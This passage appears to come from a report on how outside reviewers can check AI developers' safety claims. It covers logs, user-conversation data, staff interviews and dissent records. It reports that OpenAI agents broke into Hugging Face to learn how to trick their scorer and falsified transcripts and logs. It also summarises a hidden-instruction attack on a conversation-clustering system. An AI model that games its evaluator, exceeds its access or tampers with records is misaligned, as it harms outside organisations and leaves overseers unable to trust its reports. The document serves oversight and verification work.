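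Hugging Face's records provide a more independent check. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Either company alone would have had a much weaker case that the two incidents were the same.

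A reviewer with access to both companies' logs could go further:

1. Choose 100 of the attackers' requests at random from Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Requests that don't appear point to missing or altered transcripts.
2. Choose 100 actions against Hugging Face from the transcripts and look for them in its logs. If an action has no match, the transcript may be false or Hugging Face may not have logged it.
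3. Compare the times and contents of the matching entries. A request that both companies logged could still have done something different from what the transcript shows.

Estimated times need a separate check. OpenAI's transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the times on either side. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, enough to make a warning appear to come after the action it preceded. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found their estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

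Even Hugging Face's logs are open to some doubt, because the agents had administrator-level access to some of its systems. For the most important events, a reviewer might also want records from a cloud provider or another company that the agents didn't break into.

### Comparing the two reports

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report covered far more of the history, including the missed warnings, the later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and possible causes in training. The investigators' report gave much more detail about how the agents reasoned and worked together, and about the weaknesses in the evidence.

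Forlini points out that OpenAI omitted the prompt it had given the agents and examples of the messages they sent each other. The investigators quoted many messages and summarised the instructions.

The reports also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators told Forlini that the agents already knew how to generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

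The difference matters for a safety case because better protection of the answers would deal with an agent that steals them but do little about one that tries to deceive its evaluator.

The two accounts of altered records are hard to reconcile. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a separate, unaffected log, in which case reviewers should have that log too. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement appears to be wrong. A reviewer could settle the question by comparing one of the 96 transcripts with the version the monitors received.

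Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because OpenAI supplied nearly all the investigators' data and used their work in its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Objections to the terms

Critics argued that three people with six days and seven questions could not properly investigate an incident of this size. They also criticized the investigation for excluding the attack on OpenAI's own systems and for relying on a model that had taken part in the incident. Some objected to calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. They wanted something closer to an air crash investigation, in which the company cannot refuse access.

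The investigators partly answer this in their report. They say OpenAI was forthcoming, invited them back twice and provided unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. They believe bringing in outsiders early is valuable and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. They also worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from sharing information about the next incident.

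They admit that this worry, and METR's need for good relations with AI companies, influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it supports the critics' point about independence. The critics are less convincing if they mean that the investigation achieved little, because it established that agents had falsified transcripts and measured how much of the record was missing. Its findings are strongest on what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, and are not a judgement on OpenAI's safety as a whole.

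### When a developer reports no incidents

In October 2026, METR reported that a three-week test found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A developer with gaps in its monitoring can honestly report "no incidents observed" even if incidents have happened.

If a company's monitors cover 60% of its agents' activity and catch half of the incidents there, they would catch 30% of all incidents. If four incidents occurred independently, the chance of missing all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A report of no incidents therefore means little unless reviewers also know the monitors' coverage and catch rate.

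On 18 July 2026, a week after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could still honestly have said that it had not observed them doing so.

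## Studying real-world use without exposing users

The logs of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in mostly record what the developer's own agents did. Once a company releases a model, the evidence about its safeguards is in customers' conversations, which can include medical histories, unpublished accounts and other people's secrets. Reviewers need those conversations to check how often people misuse the model, how much misuse the safeguards miss, and whether the model harms its users.

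Developers usually support claims about real-world use with summary statistics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), for example, reports that about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations, so the figure represents about five. Allowing for chance, a typical sample of that size might contain two to twelve. If the classifier missed half of the violations, the true rate would be twice as high. Nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations the classifier counted as harmless to check whether it did.

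A reported fall in misuse can be just as hard to check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by companies copying Claude by around 90% to 99%. But Anthropic can measure harvesting only by accounts it recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if a copier moved to accounts it doesn't recognise.

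Harm to users is even harder to measure. A conversation about stopping a medication usually ends before the user acts, so even a reviewer who read the full transcript couldn't tell whether the advice hurt the user.

### Why the conversations are hard to share

Under EU data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data and cannot freely reuse data it collected for another purpose. Information about health, religion and political opinions gets extra protection. The law does not apply to truly anonymous data, but conversations are difficult to anonymise because people describe themselves in so much detail.

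Contracts with business customers add further limits. A developer normally processes these customers' data on their instructions, under terms such as OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). A bank or law firm may be allowed to show some of its material only to certain staff, and an evaluator's agreement with the developer doesn't lift that restriction.

Some customers have zero-retention agreements. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep these customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to report. For the rest of this traffic, the developer has no stored prompts or responses to show a reviewer.

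Users may also object to outsiders reading their conversations, even when the law allows it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about their privacy and that people at third-party companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent.

The AI Evaluator Forum exempts sensitive data about customers and other third parties from its access conditions. This is reasonable, but a developer could meet every condition and still withhold the evidence needed to check its claims about misuse.

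### Counts and clusters

Aggregate counts reveal the least. A reviewer can check that the totals add up and compare them over time, but can't check how the developer classified any conversation. Counts can still expose people in small groups. If a table of 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, a reader can work out that exactly one showed high frustration, even if the developer suppressed that row.

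Automated clustering reveals more about what people do. Anthropic described its system in *Clio* (2024) and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
2. An algorithm groups similar answers.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users.
4. Another model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group.
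5. A final model checks the summaries for private information.

The minimum group size protects users but makes the system less useful for safety work. With a minimum of 50 conversations, five election violations could never form their own group. They would be left out or grouped with other conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. If the model is asked to identify a fault in every conversation, it will find one. Anthropic's published accuracy checks covered the topics of conversations, not judgements about how Claude behaved.

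*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to extract private information from a local copy of the system. The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, one fewer than the minimum group size, with hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. If the target's chat joins the group, it becomes just large enough for the system to publish a summary. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target chats, almost always correctly.

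Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and Anthropic reveals the sampling dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. They prefer systems with formal guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about a user.

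For broad social research, Anthropic has the better argument. If it samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a particular chat will fail 999 times out of 1,000, however many chats the attacker plants. But a safety reviewer might ask to study every conversation the filter flagged in a month, which would leave flagged users without the protection of sampling.

### Questions the reviewer writes

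A reviewer has more control if they write the questions and the developer runs them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that could help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish unflattering findings.

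The studies covered how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers, but none tested a safeguard. The data excluded Team and Enterprise customers and those who connect their own software to the model through the API, so a safeguard test using the same method would have missed most business use.

Badly worded questions were a problem because nobody could check the answers against the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groupings. A reviewer could catch some of these errors by writing a few hundred conversations with known answers and having the developer mix them into the sample.

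Anthropic withheld or edited groups that described how users got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, and Anthropic explained each one, but a reviewer of safeguards would most want to see these groups. At least one reviewer should be able to read them under stricter confidentiality terms.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified none but linked one group to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare harms.

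### Reading the conversations

A reviewer who can read a de-identified sample in a secure room can check the developer's labels and notice kinds of harm that nobody thought to count. But removing names doesn't always hide who the users are. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. In a secure room, the reviewer can't take the text away to compare it with other sources, but might still recognise a colleague or a local news story.

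Data shared with consent can reveal the most, because participants may agree to let outsiders read their full responses or interview them. Anthropic may share responses from its research interviews with outside researchers, subject to participants' choices. A reviewer could use conversations shared with consent to measure how often an automated classifier makes mistakes. These conversations would be a poor guide to the amount of misuse, since people planning a crime are unlikely to volunteer. Participants may also mention relatives or clients who have not consented.

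### The ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure of conversations to outsiders came from a copyright lawsuit. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other news publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. But the publishers couldn't have used those alone to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

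According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, a magistrate judge rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and hand over the matches, and a district judge upheld the order. Safety reviewers have the same reason to refuse a developer's selection, but they can't use a lawsuit to get the rest.

De-identification caused another dispute. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* that in January 2026 the magistrate judge called the amount OpenAI had redacted "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work and redact less. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from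 repeating protected text. Logs from before and after a new safeguard would be similarly useful to a safety reviewer.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports their allegation that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit. Whatever the court decides, reviewers should ask which datasets a developer has prepared for its own use before accepting that a sample would be too difficult to produce.

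### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data from very large online platforms and search engines. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks the application and sends the company a request. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

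The European Commission says one purpose of this access is to assess whether companies' measures against systemic risks work, which is very close to reviewing a safeguard. Companies must also document the data they provide. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, lists metadata and change logs among the requirements. A reviewer could use a change log to tell whether a fall in reported misuse reflected a change in behaviour or a new definition.

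| Terms | ChatGPT logs | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | A federal court | A national regulator |
| Who receives the data | Parties to the lawsuit | Vetted researchers independent of commercial interests |
| What they receive | First, 20 million conversations, without temporary, deleted or enterprise chats | Only data necessary for research on systemic risks in the EU |
| How users are protected | De-identification, a confidentiality order and a ban on copying irrelevant data | Conditions set by the regulator, which can require a secure processing environment |
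| What can be published | Limited by the confidentiality order | Researchers must commit to making results public free of charge |

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to an AI developer only if the Commission has designated one of its services as a very large platform or search engine. A non-profit evaluator might qualify as a researcher, but a consultancy probably wouldn't. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research.

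### A filter that misses 1%

Suppose a developer says its filter misses 1% of harmful requests, because it missed 10 of the 1,000 known harmful requests that staff sent it. The test measures how well the filter catches requests that staff knew how to write, but real users may phrase theirs differently.

In one month, the product stores 10 million conversations. The filter flags 12,000, and staff confirm that 9,900 of these are harmful. If the 1% miss rate is right, about 100 harmful conversations remain among the 9,988,000 it did not flag. To check that rate, the reviewer needs a sample of the unflagged conversations, because reading the flagged ones would show only how many were false alarms.

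The reviewer reads 10,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and finds three harmful ones. If the developer's figure were right, the chance of finding three or more would be about 1 in 6,500. The reviewer's estimates are:

Missed conversations ≈ 3/10,000 × 9,988,000 ≈ 3,000

Miss rate ≈ 3,000 / (9,900 + 3,000) ≈ 23%

With only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 47%, but all of it is well above 1%.

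Finding none would be much less informative. The usual upper bound, three divided by the sample size, would still allow about 3,000 missed conversations, or a miss rate of 23%. Lowering the upper bound on the miss rate to 1% would require a sample of about 300,000 conversations with none harmful. Even if the developer's figure were exactly right, a sample that large would typically contain three harmful conversations.

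The reviewer could refute the claim with less work by starting with the 100,000 unflagged conversations that the filter scored as most suspicious. If 20 out of 2,000 chosen at random from this group are harmful, the group contains about 1,000 missed cases, which alone would put the miss rate at about 9%. But finding no harmful conversations in the sample wouldn't confirm the claim, because the filter might give its lowest scores to the kinds of harm it is worst at detecting.

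### Traffic that nobody stored

The 10 million conversations exclude those from zero-retention customers. Suppose the filter misses 100 of 10,000 harmful conversations in the stored traffic, or 1%, but misses 1,000 of 2,000 in the rest. The overall miss rate is then 1,100 out of 12,000, or about 9%, and reviewers could not discover this by sampling stored conversations.

More misuse probably goes undetected in zero-retention traffic, because its filters have traditionally checked each request separately and an attacker can split a job into steps that look harmless on their own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

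Anthropic responded to this risk in June 2026 by keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) introduced an alternative in which customers store the conversations themselves and automated systems search them for patterns. Eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready, so reviewers can never examine those conversations.

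The new system entered public beta in November. According to Pogorelec, its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations. Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", but these are unrelated to the arguments that reviewers assess. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. When OpenAI announced it in August, The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that outsiders could not yet check whether it worked as described.

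These systems are better for safety than deleting everything immediately. But customers now decide whether anyone learns if an alert was real. Unless they report back, the developer can't calculate its false alarm rate, let alone its miss rate. A reviewer would need each customer's permission to sample the unflagged conversations.

A few customers might agree to let a reviewer's program search their logs, perhaps inside a secure enclave, and return only counts. Reviewers can also test the monitoring without using anyone else's data by opening their own accounts on the same terms as these customers, spreading a simulated attack across several sessions, and seeing which alerts arrive. This would show whether the system catches attacks the reviewers can think of, but not how many real attacks it misses.

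Developers should also publish the share of their traffic that falls under each retention arrangement. They can calculate this by counting requests without reading them.

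## Interviewing staff and reading records of dissent

A company's logs can show that a test stopped halfway, but often only the person who stopped it knows why. Staff can tell a reviewer which tests they dropped, which results surprised them and who argued against a release. They can also point to records that a reviewer would not think to request. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's legal commitments to its charitable mission, quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that incidents related to the Hugging Face break-in "have been happening for a while". The remark proves little by itself, but a reviewer who heard it would ask for the earlier incident tickets.

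Even an accurate log can mislead a reader who doesn't know the system behind it. Wijk and colleagues could not have learned from the transcripts of that break-in alone that the agents misunderstood how the scorer worked.

Staff also forget things, defend their own work and hold grudges. A reviewer should treat what they say as a lead to follow up.

### How to run the interviews

1. Choose people across the ranks. The reviewer should work from a staff list and include the engineer who ran a test, the manager who summarised it, the executive who relied on the summary, and someone who has since left the team. If the company chooses, it can pick people who agree with it.
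2. See each person alone, and explain first who will read the notes and what the reviewer may publish. The reviewer can't promise more secrecy than the access contract allows.
3. Ask open questions. "Which result surprised you most?" can produce an answer the reviewer had not thought of, while "Was the March test run properly?" invites a yes.
4. Show documents only afterwards. Someone who has just read the official memo may start to remember events the way the memo describes them.
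5. Ask who disagreed, and who else the reviewer should see.
6. Check each important statement against a record.
7. Record refusals, including people the company did not make available and questions that a lawyer stopped.

In the invented March example, a developer claimed its model could not break into a company network, and staff had dropped a run with a higher score. The table shows how a reviewer might check what people say about it.

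| Statement | Record to check | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead: "We dropped the run because it was buggy" | The bug ticket and its date | If the ticket is later than the score, the score may have prompted the search for a bug |
| Engineer: "I told my manager it looked wrong" | Messages and meeting invitations | The conversation may have been spoken, so the reviewer should ask the manager separately |
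| Executive: "Nobody objected" | Comments on drafts of the release memo | The objection may have stopped at a lower level |
| Security lead: "We monitor every agent" | The list of running agents and the list of logged ones | The speaker may be describing the plan instead of the system |

Whom reviewers interview matters more than how many people they interview. If 10 of the 50 people working on a system know about a fault, reviewers who interview 10 people at random have about an 8% chance of missing everyone who knows. If only two people know, the chance of missing both is 64%. Reviewers can best find those two by asking every interviewee who else to see.

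### METR's questions and interviews

METR began its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report by sending the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, with brief explanations. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that monitoring likely to catch this had been in place. Another was that researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Such a broad item makes it harder for a company to excuse an omission later by saying that nobody asked.

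METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, presumably so that they could spot mistakes. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their understanding matched them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could privately contact them and other staff to arrange one-to-one interviews.

METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the employee's account and the company's answers, but one interview can't rule out many problems. The written questions were more useful because they led Anthropic to correct what it had said about training pressure on its model's chain of thought.

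METR also asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, related to sabotage risks or mitigations. This reply is narrower than the question, because an employee could have complained that the report was overconfident without alleging that anyone broke the policy.

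In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire it had first used in its Frontier Risk Report. Asking the same questions about each new model lets a reviewer see which answers changed and ask why.

Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to Wijk and colleagues about the Hugging Face break-in while OpenAI was still investigating it. Early interviews let a reviewer hear from staff before the company has settled on an official account. But honest early answers can later turn out to be wrong, so the reviewer needs to be able to interview the same people again.

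### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI allow it to publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped running a deception test after a bad result. Apollo could look for the abandoned run in the test logs and publish what it finds. If it finds nothing, it can ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn only that Apollo heard something it could not publish.

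The rule has some merit. It keeps office rumours out of public reports, and a formal attestation commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark does not. A false attestation about catastrophic risk could also break state laws against misleading statements.

A request for attestation can expose the source. If only three people knew about the deception test, OpenAI can infer from a request to attest to its cancellation that one of them talked. Apollo should therefore search the records first and ask for attestations in batches that mix sensitive points with routine ones. A better rule would let the reviewer publish an unattested statement without naming the speaker, mark it as unconfirmed, and print the company's reply beside it.

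Reviewers should also keep a written log of every request and answer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of interpreting the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A log of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's replies would help outsiders judge who is right.

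### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation.

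OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denied dismissing the researchers for their safety warnings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

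The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
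- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. The letter says she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

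They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't publish, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But OpenAI could, without revealing any secret, state which rule each person broke and when the rule took effect. An independent reviewer could then compare the rule with Korbak's messages to METR and with how OpenAI treated other staff who spoke to outsiders.

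Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make OpenAI staff more cautious with reviewers. An engineer who doesn't know what is allowed will probably say less to the next evaluator. The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and it asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the firings as evidence against letting companies do so.

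Access agreements should give named staff written permission to answer a reviewer's questions and bar the company from punishing good-faith answers. They should cover former employees too. Apollo is reviewing the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable, and it would have good reason to interview Korbak, who had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models became harder to monitor.

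### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A report is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

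| Protection | Who may receive the report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| US nuclear rules | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the employer, among others | Reinstatement and back pay; the NRC can also fine the plant or act against its licence |

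None of these expressly protects an employee who speaks to a private evaluator such as METR. Staff at an AI company are therefore safer taking a concern to the attorney general than answering an invited reviewer's question, unless the access agreement protects them. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which is closer to what reviewers need. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed their "Right to Warn" letter in full.

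Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids plants and their contractors to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and bans agreements that would stop workers from taking those concerns to the agency. It also treats employees' fear of speaking up as a safety problem in itself. In 2016 it sent the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee a letter about a "chilled work environment" after finding that control room operators did not feel free to raise concerns. An AI regulator with similar power could have asked OpenAI how it would ensure that its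 remaining safety staff felt free to speak up.

### What decision records show

A release memo shows what information the people who approved a model were given. A reviewer should compare it with its drafts and with the technical reports it was based on. Suppose the testing team wrote "we could not rule out sabotage", the memo said "we found no evidence of sabotage", and the board paper said "the model passed its sabotage tests". Each sentence could be defensible, but the board would not know that the testers were unsure.

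The reviewer should also ask when each document reached its readers. A forty-page risk assessment that arrives an hour before a vote probably did not influence the vote. Minutes help here, although they often record only the decision. Directors' requests for more information can be more revealing, because they show which answers the directors did not accept.

A memo may record no objections because everyone agreed, because nobody asked for any, or because objectors used another channel. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A reviewer who read only the company's release files might not learn how many people signed it.

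### How Challenger's engineers lost the argument

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that cold weather could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's staff left the conference call to confer, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company reversed its position and faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

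The fax did not mention that engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it. The Marshall managers did not tell the officials with final authority over the launch about the dispute. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that those officials did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. A reviewer who saw only the fax would have concluded that Thiokol was united.

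The engineers' case also looked weaker than it was, because the discussion centred on flights with damaged O-rings and left out most of the undamaged ones. The commission counted both. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 0.3%:

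C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

A reviewer who finds an overruled objection should test it against all the data, including runs where nothing went wrong, because the objector may have had only an evening to make the argument.

### Differing Professional Opinions

Under one of the NRC's two formal processes for staff disagreement, an employee asked to approve a document can refuse and attach written reasons, which stay with the document as it moves up the management chain. If Thiokol and NASA had followed that rule, McDonald's objection would have been attached to Thiokol's fax recommending launch.

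The other process, the Differing Professional Opinion, lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already taken:

1. The employee normally tries to resolve the matter informally first.
2. They submit a written statement of the agency's position, their own view, and the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt it.
3. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies.
4. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who were not directly involved. One member comes from a list the employee proposes.
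5. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, so that it can't answer an easier question.
6. It examines the evidence and sends its recommendations to the senior manager, who decides and gives reasons.
7. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.
8. The agency tracks any follow-up work and can publish the file if the employee wants it public.

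In 2013, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met its earthquake requirements. He lost, and lost his appeal in 2014, but the agency released the file, so outsiders could read his reasoning and the reply and judge which was stronger.

The process does not guarantee fair treatment. Managers still make the decision, and some NRC employees have reported that disagreeing harmed their careers. The process can also take months, by which time a developer may have released its next model. Developers could use the attached objection before a release and the panel for disputes about methods, such as whether a test can detect deliberate underperformance.

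### What developers' frameworks promise

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came fairly close to requiring the company to pass on dissent. Before deploying a model that might need stronger safeguards, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. They also had to share the underlying capability report and any internal and external feedback. An objection would presumably count as feedback, but the policy did not specify who had to write it down or whether anyone could summarise it before it was shared. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously.

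Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and request information. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names internal councils that may approve the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold. Neither framework appears to require a record of who disagreed and why.

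California law partly fills this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns, update them monthly on what the company has done, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. But an engineer's concern that a test was weak may not be serious enough to qualify.

Little is known about what OpenAI's committee hears in practice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He added that its requests for more information had caused other delays and that the company had not resisted. His testimony is evidence that the committee has influence, but this evidence only became public through the trial.

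Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures to contain agents before the Hugging Face break-in. A reviewer should ask whether anyone disagreed with the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue, and whether any disagreement reached a director. The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, the directors may depend on the managers they oversee to tell them which disagreements matter.

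### Will people write less?

Companies can object that employees will stop writing candid memos if outsiders may read them. Evidence from the US Federal Reserve supports this objection. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the public could read transcripts of their meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found that newer members conformed more, but that they came better prepared. They judged that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

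A confidential review exposes staff less than public transcripts do, because a safety reviewer can read a memo without publishing it. The reviewer can also leave out names, unless a senior decision-maker's identity is essential to the finding. These protections won't help much if a court can later order the company to hand over the same memo.

NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of aviation mistakes from pilots and others and removes their names. The US aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. An independent body could collect reports from AI company staff on similar terms.

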